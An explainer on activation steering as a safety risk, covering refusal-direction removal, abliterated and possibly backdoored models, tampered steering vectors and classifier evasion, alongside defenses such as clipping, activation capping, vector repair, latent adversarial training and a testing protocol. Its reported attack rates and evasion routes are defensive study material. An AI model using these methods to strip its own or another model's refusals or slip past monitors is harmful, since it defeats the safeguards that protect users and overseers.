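Settings are easy to share. Goodfire's customers, for example, could save a set of feature edits as a file and load it later. Someone who installs another person's vector can't easily check it, because its overlap with the refusal direction only partly predicts harm, and because, like Hewitt's vector, it may behave differently at an untested strength.

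Modified models are the clearest evidence that many people accept this kind of risk. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. Users already expect them to answer harmful requests, so the danger to users is instead a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The uploader could add one while removing the refusals. Finding that the file differs from the original would not reveal the backdoor, because removing the refusals also changes the file.

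In one experiment, researchers tried to use steering to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters. A vector built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models worked no better than random directions. A vector built from the trigger worked better, but a victim wouldn't know the trigger. The models were small and the experiment tested one defense, so other ways of finding backdoors might do better.

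### Owners of open weights

Someone who runs an open-weight model on a computer they control can add any vector at any layer, examine every activation, and make as many attempts as their computing budget allows without anyone seeing the failures. They could also fine-tune the model to stop refusing, but steering is often quicker. Unlike a jailbreak prompt, steering doesn't need new wording for each request.

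*Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026) tested four families of open-weight models as agents that carry out tasks with tools. Steering against the refusal direction cut refusals on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks, from 29–85% to 0–3%. Completion of harmful tasks reached 73% on GPT-OSS-120B. The models largely kept their general knowledge and their skill at calling functions.

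Providers use software separate from the model's weights to reject temperatures, clip out-of-range numbers, filter replies and ban accounts. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model with their own software and can leave those steps out. They can also use controls that providers have withdrawn, including temperature and prefill, because they choose how tokens are sampled and how each reply begins.

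## Does clipping settings to a known range stop the attacks?

Clipping stops attacks that depend on an excessive value but does little against other attacks. It takes little computation, and a provider that runs the model on its own servers can apply it to every request. Which attacks it stops depends on whether the provider clips the number a user enters, the size of the vector added to the model, or the resulting activation.

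### What each kind of clipping guarantees

The simplest version works on the number. If a setting c may run from a to b, the program replaces it with

c′ = min(max(c, a), b)

Clipping prevents the model from receiving a score outside the range. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 9, it changes a request for 12 to 9 and a request for −3 to 0. But clipping numbers one at a time can break a rule they must satisfy together, such as summing to 1. Preference weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −1 sum to 1, but clipping each to between 0 and 1 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which sum to 1.5. The program then has to rescale them or return an error.

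For a steering vector, clipping the strength α is not enough, because the model receives the product αv. A user who can supply the vector can double every entry of v instead of doubling α. The provider should therefore limit the length of the product, written ‖αv‖:

added vector = αv · min(1, B / ‖αv‖)

Clipping a steering vector to a maximum length B leaves shorter vectors unchanged and shrinks longer ones to length B without changing their direction. If B is a fraction k of the activation's length, with k below 1, no clipped vector can turn the activation by more than arcsin(k), which is 30 degrees for k = 0.5. The limit doesn't restrict which way the activation turns. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* notes that some steering methods instead rotate the activation by a chosen angle or blend it with an altered copy. These methods have no added vector to shorten,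 so a provider would need a separate limit for each.

The third option is to correct the activation after steering. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, use two such corrections. One restores the activation's original length:

h′ = (h + αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + αv‖

The other takes the component of the steered activation along v, called s, and moves it into an allowed interval. With v scaled to length 1,

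h′ = h + αv + (clipped s − s) · v

In a test on Gemma 2 2B, steered to be less toxic, combining both corrections with a penalty on repeated words cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third of its earlier level. Perplexity is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, as it does when the text is garbled. These corrections protect fluency rather than safety, and they could even help an attacker, who needs a harmful answer to be readable.

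Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, give direct evidence that keeping activations at their normal length doesn't protect refusals. Their method rotates activations without changing their length. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, it raised harmful compliance to 74% on a set of 104 requests, compared with 13% for an earlier rotation method that distorts the length. The text stayed fluent at every angle they tested. A rotation can still move an activation a long way, so a limit on the distance moved would block larger rotations. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) finds that restoring the length is not always the most stable choice for fluency when the change of angle is large.

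### How activation capping works

Activation capping uses the same idea as a defense. Lu and colleagues apply it to the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates a model's default Assistant persona from the other characters it can play. At each capped layer, the program replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of the activation h along it, and τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 5 and the component is 2. The difference is 2 − 5 = −3, which is smaller than 0, so the formula subtracts −3v. This is the same as adding 3v, and it raises the component to 5. If the component were 7, the difference would be 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 would be 0, and h would not change. Ordinary steering would add 3v in both cases.

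In two dimensions, take v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), which has a component of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 along v. Capping gives

(2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

and the new component is 2.28 + 2.72 = 5. The component at right angles to v was −1 before and is still −1. The cap thus guarantees a minimum along one direction and leaves all the others alone. An activation in Qwen 3 32B has 5,120 numbers, so there are 5,119 independent directions that the cap doesn't limit. Replacing min with max in the formula turns the floor into a ceiling, which would suit a direction associated with unwanted behavior.

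To choose the floor τ, Lu and colleagues used 912,000 samples of the models answering questions, either as the Assistant or in character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the component along the axis. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability, and was also close to the Assistant's average. The paper describes the 1st percentile as a stricter cap than the 25th, so it seems to count percentiles from the Assistant end. If so, about three quarters of the samples fell below the floor.

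Capping a single layer had too little effect, so the researchers capped a block of neighboring layers at every token. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers did not report a cap for Gemma 2 27B, the third model in the study.

### How well did it work?

The cap reduced the rate of harmful answers to 1,100 persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in relative terms. Uncapped rates ranged from 65.3% to 88.5%, so a reduction of that size would still leave about 26% to 35% of answers harmful. An attacker who tried a few times would therefore still have a good chance of getting a harmful answer.

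Lu and colleagues checked for lost ability with four tests: 541 problems on following instructions, 1,400 on general knowledge, 1,000 on mathematics and 171 on emotional intelligence. They added up the percentage changes and found no overall loss at the best setting, and a few scores rose slightly. However, a gain on one test can cancel out a loss on another in that total. None of the tests covered fiction or role-play, which a floor on the Assistant Axis seems most likely to damage.

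The researchers also chose the best setting using the same jailbreaks and ability tests they reported results on. Picking the best of many settings favors those that scored well by chance, but chance can't explain most of the drop in harm, because with 1,100 prompts a rate near 30% would typically vary by only one or two percentage points. Chance matters more for the claim that the cap doesn't reduce ability, since the differences in ability scores are small. When the researchers repeated their experiments with a related direction on faster software, the software alone lowered scores by 2–3%.

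In replays of several long conversations with the cap on, Qwen stopped encouraging a user's delusions, and Llama recognized suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress instead of endorsing them. But the user's messages stayed the same in each replay, whereas a real user would have reacted to the new replies and an attacker would have tried something else.

### Languages, long conversations and adaptive attackers

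A threshold chosen in English doesn't fit other languages. Across the 31 languages tested in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Qwen 3 32B's default state lay above the English threshold only in English. In the other 30, the cap would alter activations even when the model was behaving normally as the Assistant, most of all in languages with little training text. The researchers did not test how this affects the replies. It might make the model safer in languages where its refusals are weak, or make its answers worse.

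The direction of the axis also varies by language. The cosine between the English axis and another language's axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, so a push of 1 along the English axis moves the model only 0.378 along the Swahili one. Even so, strong steering worked about as well with the English axis as with each language's own. When the researchers steered the model toward the Assistant in nine languages while attacking it with a role-play jailbreak, the share of replies that clearly gave harmful help fell from 51.1% to 22.9%. This independently supports using the axis as a defense, though the experiment used steering rather than capping.

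Restoring a model's position on the axis doesn't always restore its behavior. *ContextEcho* steered Qwen 3 32B back toward the Assistant after a long coding session had changed its tone. The model's position on the axis recovered steadily as the steering got stronger, but its tone did not, so someone monitoring only the axis would have seen a recovery that users could not. The experiment steered a single layer, and capping eight layers might have worked better.

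Steering toward a trait that sounds good can also make a model less safe. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li and colleagues steered the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 toward a conscientious, agreeable personality, and it gave unsafe answers to 60% of harmful requests, compared with 28.8% when steered toward a neutral persona. Anyone who wants to set a minimum for another "good" trait should first measure how increasing it affects refusals.

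No published study seems to have tested activation capping against attackers who adapt to it. Lu and colleagues tested it on a fixed, existing collection of persona jailbreaks. Ordinary technical questions keep the model near the Assistant end of the axis, so a harmful request that looks like one might never trigger the cap. In experiments, models near that end rarely gave harmful answers, but nobody was searching for exceptions. A provider that sells steering has to apply the cap after adding the customer's vector, or the customer can push the activation back below the floor.

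Experiments with other defenses suggest that this gap matters. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two ways of training models to treat a reworded harmful request like the original. When attackers adapted, one method remained effective on most models, while the other lost much of its protection.

Even a test with a well-informed attacker can make a defense look stronger than it is. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses steering to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the material it reads. Its developers gave an automated attacker the exact direction and strength of the defense, and the attack brought no clear gain. But the attack targeted a point in the reply that none of the 306 successful attacks observed had used, so the developers declined to call the defense robust.

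### What gets past the limits

The table shows the simplest kind of clipping applied to different dangerous requests. The scores in the first and third rows range from 0 to 4 in training.

| Request | After clipping | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 7, harmlessness 7 | 4 and 4 | A setting the model was trained on |
| Toxicity 9, the top of its trained scale | 9 | Toxic replies, as trained |
| Helpfulness 4, harmlessness 0, never seen together | 4 and 0 | Behavior that training left open |
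| A steering vector at a permitted strength | Same strength | Any harm its direction does there |
| A hostile system prompt | No number to clip | The whole prompt reaches the model |

Clipping makes only requests with out-of-range settings safer. A model can stop refusing harmful requests at steering strengths that leave it fully capable, so a limit that allows useful steering will usually allow some harmful steering too.

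Clipping can also make a request more dangerous. A model that was not trained on a toxicity score of 12 might ignore it, but clipping changes the score to 9, which the model was trained to follow. Steering has the same problem when harm peaks at a moderate strength, as it did with Falcon 3 7B. If a provider put the upper limit near that peak, a user who asked for a very high strength would get the most harmful one available. Returning an error instead avoids this and lets honest users know that something was wrong with their request.

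A program could move each requested combination of numbers to the nearest point in the convex hull of the training settings. This would block the attack in the third row, but honest users would lose some control. If every training reply had equal helpfulness and harmlessness scores, a user who asks for a helpfulness of 4 and a harmlessness of 3 would get 3.5 for both.

Text offers nothing to clip except a prompt's length, and a short prompt can be as hostile as a long one.

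### Where should the limits go?

One limit rarely suits every vector. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) notes that the same strength may move one trait twice as far as another. Its method finds the range of strengths over which each vector steers well and converts the user's setting, between −1 and 1, to a strength in that range. The range always includes zero. If it runs from −0.8 to 1.3, a setting of 1 becomes a strength of 1.3. A single linear conversion would turn a setting of 0 into a strength of 0.25, so a developer who wants 0 to mean "no steering" has to scale positive and negative settings separately. The method chooses ranges by how well the trait responds and doesn't check refusals.

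The strength needed to change refusals varies at least as much. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), it differed fivefold between features in a small Gemma model, and 12 of the 100 features never changed refusals enough to meet the researchers' threshold at any strength they tried. A limit low enough for the most sensitive feature would make many of the others nearly useless.

Developers have to set a safe limit for each vector by measuring its effects. Suppose a developer tests strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and finds harmful compliance rates of 0%, 1%, 6%, 2% and 0%. If the most they will accept is 2%, the upper limit has to be 0.5. A limit of 1.5 or 2 would also allow a strength of 1, and the rates at those higher strengths may be low only because the output is incoherent. If the vector needs a strength of 1 to have its intended effect, no range is both safe and useful, and the developer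 has to change the vector or drop it. The developer may have little room to adjust the strength. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an account of steering Llama toward a single subject, found that the best strength was about half the typical length of a layer's activations and that only a narrow range around it worked.

To set a cap on activations, the developer can compare wanted and unwanted behavior. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) does this to keep a model describing a concept in plain English instead of acting it out. It measures the cosine between the activation and a chosen direction for both kinds of reply, then sets a floor on the cosine midway between the tails of the two distributions. If the cosine rarely falls below 0.3 for wanted replies and rarely exceeds 0.1 for unwanted ones, the floor is 0.2. When the two distributions overlap, any floor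 will disturb some good replies or let through some bad ones.

Tighter limits also remove things people want, such as abusive dialogue for games or the better scores that reward-conditioned agents got on some Atari games when asked for higher rewards. A provider can keep wide limits for customers it has checked and narrow ones for everyone else, but the protection then depends on how well it checks them.

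### Limits in real steering tools

Public steering tools mostly set their limits to keep the text readable. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes a tool that steers a model toward any concept a user names. Its developers first chose three strengths that suited one concept and reused them for all the others. But a strength that gently turned the conversation to expense management could make the model incoherent when the concept was 17th-century Dutch painting. The finished tool offers three presets for each model, recalibrated on a range of concepts. These presets prevent users from picking an extreme strength while still letting them choose almost any direction.

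The developers also found that the right limit on strength depends on how many layers receive the vector, and which ones. They generated 1,280 replies with Gemma 3 27B. None of the replies broke down when they steered five widely spaced layers, even at the highest strength, but 83% broke down at a lower strength when they steered twelve neighboring layers late in the network. They measured coherence, so even the presets have not been tested for harmful compliance.

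*DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool, limits each of its style sliders to between −1.5 and 1.5 and adds the resulting vectors together. If six sliders control perpendicular directions of length 1, setting all six to their limits adds a vector of length 1.5 × √6, about 3.7. If the directions partly agree, the total is longer, up to 9. The provider would need to limit the sum as well as each slider, and even a short sum can be a combination that nobody has tested. *EasySteer* (2025), a framework for running steered models, lets one request apply several vectors and leaves the user to decide whether to add them or give one priority.

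The public research site Neuronpedia gives users much more freedom. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, users can set a strength for each feature, multiply all the strengths by a further number, and upload their own vectors. With a multiplier of 4, a slider set to 10 has an effective strength of 40, so limiting the slider alone would do little to limit the effective strength. The site also offers capping as a steering method, but the user chooses the threshold. The documentation lists no maximum strength, though the site limits users to 240 steering requests an hour. At that rate, someone could try 1,000 features on one harmful request in a little over four hours.

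When people run a model on their own computer, no provider limits the settings. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) points out that llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, can apply a downloaded vector with a single command-line option. Ready-made vectors for several well-known models are on Hugging Face. A careful user can keep the strength low, but if someone has tampered with the examples used to make the vector, the danger comes from its direction, which lowering the strength doesn't change.

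## What other defenses hold across the whole range of settings?

Limiting strength can't fix a steering vector whose direction does harm at ordinary strengths. Other defenses correct the vector, train the model to withstand it, check the model's output, or find harmful settings before others do.

### Learning which part of a vector to remove

Li and Kasneci developed CAST, a method that removes the part of a finished steering vector that weakens refusals. Li and colleagues had tested removing the standard refusal direction, but that undid less than half of the harm. CAST therefore uses the same projection with a learned direction, which starts out random and is improved by gradient descent. After the projection, CAST rescales the vector to its original length.

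A judge's verdict of "harmful" or "safe" gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so the program watches the probabilities of words typical of refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Over the first four tokens of the reply to a harmful request, it averages

D = Σ p(s) · log( p(s) / q(s) )

where the sum runs over the refusal tokens s, p is the unsteered model's probability and q is the steered model's. Suppose there is one refusal token, with an unsteered probability of 0.9. If steering lowers this to 0.5, D is 0.53. If steering raises it to 0.95, D is −0.05, so the program gains by making the model more cautious than it was to begin with.

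The program adjusts the vector under two constraints. On prompts about the intended behavior, the model's predictions must stay close to those under the original vector. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, steering must not make refusal words more likely. The program raises the weight on a constraint while the vector violates it and lowers the weight once it is satisfied. Both constraints are necessary. When Li and Kasneci dropped them for a Llama vector that promotes corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), harmful compliance fell slightly further, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 percentage points.

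The training set has 1,844 harmful requests, some plain and some wrapped in one of three fixed jailbreak templates. Repairing a model with seven or eight billion parameters takes about 90 minutes on one data-center GPU.

### How much safety does the repair restore?

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. They made each harmful request in seven ways, once plainly and six times with a jailbreak. Three of the jailbreaks were automated attacks that the training had not included. At a strength of 1, average harmful compliance fell from 35.0% to 15.7% on Qwen2.5 7B, from 26.8% to 7.5% on Qwen2.5 14B, and from 12.5% to 2.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. Both Qwen models complied less often than they did without steering, and Llama was within a percentage point of its unsteered rate. The table gives the worst of the 21 combinations of behavior and attack.

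| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.5% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.6% | 59.5% | 35.9% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 8.3% |

The repaired vectors still produced 105% of the original change in behavior on Qwen 7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen 14B, as scored by another model on a scale from 0 to 10. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by at most 3.2 points compared with the unsteered model.

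The method also worked on a vector that only makes replies shorter. Before the repair, this vector raised harmful compliance on Qwen 7B by 8.0 points. Afterward, compliance was 12.3 points below the unsteered rate, and the replies were just as short. But each vector needs its own repair. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for their three main behaviors and removed the average from a sycophancy vector. This reduced the increase in harmful compliance only from 10.6 points to 4.7.

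The program learned its directions at strengths of 0.5 or less, and the tests went up to 1.5. Averaged over the three behaviors, no combination of model, strength and attack ended more than 4.6 points above the unsteered rate, but the results for individual behaviors were uneven. The 4.6-point average comes from Llama at a strength of 1.5 under one jailbreak, where the three increases were 0.4, 0.8 and 12.5 points. The largest was for corrigibility. The original corrigibility vector had added 47.2 points, so the repair still removed most of the harm at three times the highest strength used in training. On Qwen 14B, corrigibility had its largest remaining increase, 7.1 points, at a strength of only 0.5, and almost none at 1.5 under the same attack.

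These experiments also provide evidence about why steering weakens refusals. Reversing the original vectors mostly made the Qwen models safer, as expected if the vectors overlap with refusal. Strong steering in either direction made Llama less safe, which looks more like a general disturbance. The repair helped in both cases, which suggests that even in Llama, part of the disturbance can be removed.

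### When can an attacker skip the repair?

The repair has to be applied before the vector is used, so it protects only people who control that step. A developer can repair the vectors behind its own presets, and an attacker who can only send messages is then limited to the repaired versions. A host that accepts uploaded vectors can repair them too, as long as it applies the repair itself rather than trusting the customer to have done it. The repair doesn't stop someone running open weights on their own computer, because they can use the original vector.

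The intermediate case is a supplier who tampers with a vector that other people install. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* describes an attack that replaces a limited number of words in the example texts with close neighbors, so that the texts still read naturally but the resulting vector steers the model away from refusing. The swaps can shift the vector only by a bounded amount, along a direction that the user could also compute and remove, so a repair should help against this attack.

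A supplier who knows about the repair might evade it more successfully. CAST removes one direction, learned at low strengths, and Hewitt's experiments show that someone can train a vector to behave differently at another strength. The repair also preserves the vector's effect on the prompts that represent its purpose. If that purpose is to stop refusals, as with the compliance vector that Xiong and colleagues tested, preserving the effect may keep the repair from restoring much safety.

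### Training the model to withstand disturbances

*Latent adversarial training* changes the model instead of the vector. During training, a program disturbs the model's activations in whatever way makes a harmful answer most likely, and the model learns to refuse anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as

min over models, max over δ with ‖δ‖ < ε, of loss(refusal) − loss(harmful answer)

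Here δ is the disturbance, ε limits its length, and the loss of a text is low when the disturbed model gives that text a high probability. MAESTRO has the same structure, except that its adversary picks preference weights. In this experiment ε was 6.0, and the program disturbed the input embeddings and three layers, improving δ over 16 steps each time.

This defense is attractive for steerable models because αv is one possible δ. If training succeeded perfectly, no vector shorter than ε, in any direction, could unlock a harmful answer at those layers. In practice the search for δ is approximate, and steering may change activations that training did not perturb. For example, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed activations only at the prompt tokens, whereas steering usually continues through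 the reply.

When a jailbreak attacker wrote the start of the reply, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 48.8% of the time. Ordinary refusal training reduced this to 13.5%, and a version that added disturbances to both embeddings and activations reduced it to 6.8%. General knowledge fell by 2.5 points on MMLU.

However, a model that resists one attack can still be vulnerable to another. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama 3 8B model that had undergone latent adversarial training in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. The success rate of writing the start of the model's reply fell from 86.8% to 0%, but removing the refusal direction from the activations still succeeded 91.0% of the time, down from 92.5%.

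Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, may have found a reason. On Llama 2 7B, the training concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer directions, which makes a single direction a better target for attack. After each model's own refusal direction was removed, the model with this training refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the model without it refused 20.4%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the training may not have made the model more vulnerable, but it didn't help. More varied training data might help. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that teaching a model many different ways to begin a refusal can spread refusal over more directions and weaken this attack.

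### Does robustness extend past the disturbance used in training?

Xie and colleagues trained models to keep refusing when the refusal direction itself is removed. During training, their method randomly selects each layer with probability p, then each token within the selected layers with the same probability, and removes the direction at those tokens. On average, this removes the direction from a fraction p² of all layer and token positions, whereas the attack removes it from all of them. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B.

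| p | Share of places removed in training | Harmful compliance under attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Robustness extended past the training dose: a model trained with the direction removed in a quarter of places also coped with losing it in all of them. But a dose of 9% brought almost no benefit, and the jump after the third row could not be predicted from the rows before it. The harmless requests in this test were chosen to sound dangerous, so the last column overstates how often ordinary users would be refused. Even so, the strongest training more than doubled the refusal rate on these requests.

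The right dose also depends on the model. With the same method, Llama 2 7B still gave harmful answers to 36.9% of requests under this attack. Llama 3's conversation score on MT-Bench fell from 6.89 to 5.94.

For random disturbances, the evidence covers only one size. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, added random vectors at the layers where each model was most fragile and trained the model to give its original reply. Each vector had the same mean and spread as the activation, which made it as long as the activation, though they call such shifts minor. The attack success rate at the worst layer fell from 60% to 28% on Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 35% to 30% on Llama 3.1 8B. Training and testing used disturbances of equal length, so the results don't show what happens at twice that length.

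A defense trained at one strength may not hold at others. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), an image classifier trained against small changes to its images was only moderately robust to changes of that size. Robustness did not generally carry over from one size to another, though a classifier trained against larger changes held up well even beyond them. A developer should therefore train at least up to the largest steering strength users can reach, then test above it.

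Training this way also takes a lot of computation, because every step includes an attack. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an eight-step search for the disturbance takes about two thirds of the computation. It cuts the total by 29.6% by searching on a pruned copy of the model and training a small correction to its activations, with a moderate loss of robustness.

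A model that resists every disturbance would also resist its developer's steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that when steering pulls Llama 3.3 70B off topic, the model sometimes interrupts its reply, states that it has gone off topic and starts again. It did this in 3.8% of cases, and fine-tuning can make the behavior more common. The model doesn't distinguish hostile steering from helpful steering, so this self-correction might also interfere with defenses such as activation capping.

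### Checks that ignore the setting

A separate classifier can read the request and the reply and block harmful exchanges without knowing which setting produced them. Let m be the share of harmful replies that it misses. Then

harmful replies reaching the user = H(c) × m

If m is 5% and a steering vector raises H(c) from 2% to 38.5%, the share that gets through rises from 0.1% to 1.9%. Even at a setting where the model answers every harmful request, that share can't exceed 5%. Unlike the other defenses, this one gives the developer a limit without requiring them to find the bad setting first.

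The limit holds only if m is the same at every setting, but a setting can change m by changing how a reply looks. A persona may present the same instructions as fiction, as some of the replies that got past Goodfire's filters did, or a system prompt may ask for them in a language that the classifier handles poorly. An attacker will look for settings where both m and H(c) are high.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raises a different objection, that classifiers screening for malicious prompts can't detect a shift in the model's behavior that the user's input didn't cause. This is true of classifiers that read only the request. A classifier that reads the reply will still detect weapon instructions, whatever caused them, but it may miss bad medical advice that sounds sensible, like that from the sham medical app in Anthropic's tests.

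Modern systems combine several kinds of checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines classifiers that judge whole exchanges, a two-stage design, and probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations. Outside testers attacked the system, and Anthropic monitored it on live traffic. Probes take little compute, but they are not independent of steering in the way text classifiers are, because a steering vector changes the activations they read. A provider that sells steering would need to test its probes under steering or rely on text classifiers.

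The automated judges in steering experiments do much the same job as such classifiers, and their accuracy varies a lot. The judge that Korznikov and colleagues used did well when people checked its "unsafe" labels. But Sheshadri and colleagues hand-checked StrongReject, a widely used grader, and estimated that for some attacks most of the successes it reported may have been false alarms. Li and Kasneci also used StrongReject, so their absolute rates may be too high, though this matters less for comparing a vector before and after repair. Neither check measured m, the share of harmful replies that a judge misses. He, Lin and colleagues cite evidence that small changes to the input can flip the decisions of widely deployed safety classifiers, so m is probably higher against a determined attacker than on an ordinary test set.

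False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of harmful exchanges and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones.

The customer also must not be able to change what the classifier blocks. If the classifier uses the customer's safety config to decide what to allow, a bad config that gets past review disables both the model's refusals and the classifier. A provider can avoid this by giving the classifier a short, fixed list of things that no customer may unlock, and leaving matters such as violence in games to the config.

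### A protocol for testing settings

Testing protects nobody by itself, but it tells a developer which settings to withdraw, repair or train against. The experiments above suggest this procedure:

1. Set the bounds. Include every value that users can reach, and some beyond it in case a limit fails. Express the strength of a steering vector relative to the length of the activations.
2. Vary each control alone, in both directions, with several values between the default and the limit.
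3. Combine the controls, so that every pair of values occurs together at least once.
4. Start from the worst settings found so far, change one control at a time, and keep any change that raises harmful compliance.
5. Send each harmful request both plainly and with jailbreak prompts.
6. Retest the worst settings on new requests, and have people read the replies labeled harmful.
7. Report the maximum beside the average, along with the coherence of the replies.

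Relative strength matters in the first step because typical activation lengths varied by a factor of more than 500 among the models that Castillo and colleagues attacked. They therefore tested all of them up to twice the activation's length. Jailbreaks matter because tests with only plain requests can miss most of the increase in harmful compliance. On Qwen 14B at a strength of 1.5, the unrepaired vectors that Li and Kasneci tested raised harmful compliance by 5.2 points on plain requests and by 47.7 points with one automated attack.

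*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) provides a test suite that measures language quality, general ability and safety at each steering strength on a list, and compares each result with the unsteered model's on the same prompts. The suite doesn't search for the worst setting, so a developer using it to look for attacks would still have to add that search.

An attack's maximum success rate may differ greatly depending on whether the attacker must use one setting for every request or can choose a new one for each. Gu and colleagues disturbed Qwen2.5 7B at each of its 28 layers in turn. Disturbing the worst single layer made the model comply with 45% of the requests, but it complied with 89% when the layer could vary by request. When the researchers used gradients to choose the disturbance instead of drawing it at random, these figures rose to 74% and 100%. A test that only samples settings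 at random can therefore understate what a capable attacker would achieve.

The judge's mistakes also inflate a maximum. If the judge labels 2% of safe replies as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, then a request tried at 28 layers has a 43% chance of appearing to succeed at least once even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Chance can also make the worst setting look worse than it is. If 50 settings all have a true rate of 2% and the developer tries 100 separate requests at each, there is about an even chance that at least one setting will show a rate of 6% or more. The sixth step corrects for both problems.

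A test that finds no harmful answers calls for the same caution. If a model gives none in response to 100 requests, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of harmful answers is below about 3%.

### Why not test every combination?

A product with ten sliders and five positions on each has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 settings. Testing every setting with 100 harmful requests, each sent once plainly and once with each of three jailbreaks, would require about 3.9 billion replies. At 100 replies a second, that would take 452 days, and the developer would have to repeat the test after every model update. With an eleventh slider, the test would take more than six years.

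Covering all pairs takes far fewer replies. Ten sliders form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of positions, for 1,125 in total. Each setting tests 45 of these combinations at once, so fewer than 50 well-chosen settings can cover them all. That takes 20,000 replies, or a little over three minutes at the same speed.

Pairwise coverage would catch a problem like the earlier example of helpfulness at 4 and harmlessness at 0. It can miss a problem that requires a particular combination of three values, and there are 15,000 such combinations. It also tests each pair only once or twice, with the other eight sliders at arbitrary values, which may not be enough to reveal a problem. The search in the fourth step partly makes up for this because it can move from a slightly bad setting to a much worse one, but it will miss a dangerous setting whose neighbors all look safe.

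System prompts have no grid of settings to test. The developer can instead collect hostile prompts, personas and safety configs, translate them, and have another model write new ones based on the ones that worked. This produces a list of failures, but the developer can't calculate what share of possible prompts the tests cover.
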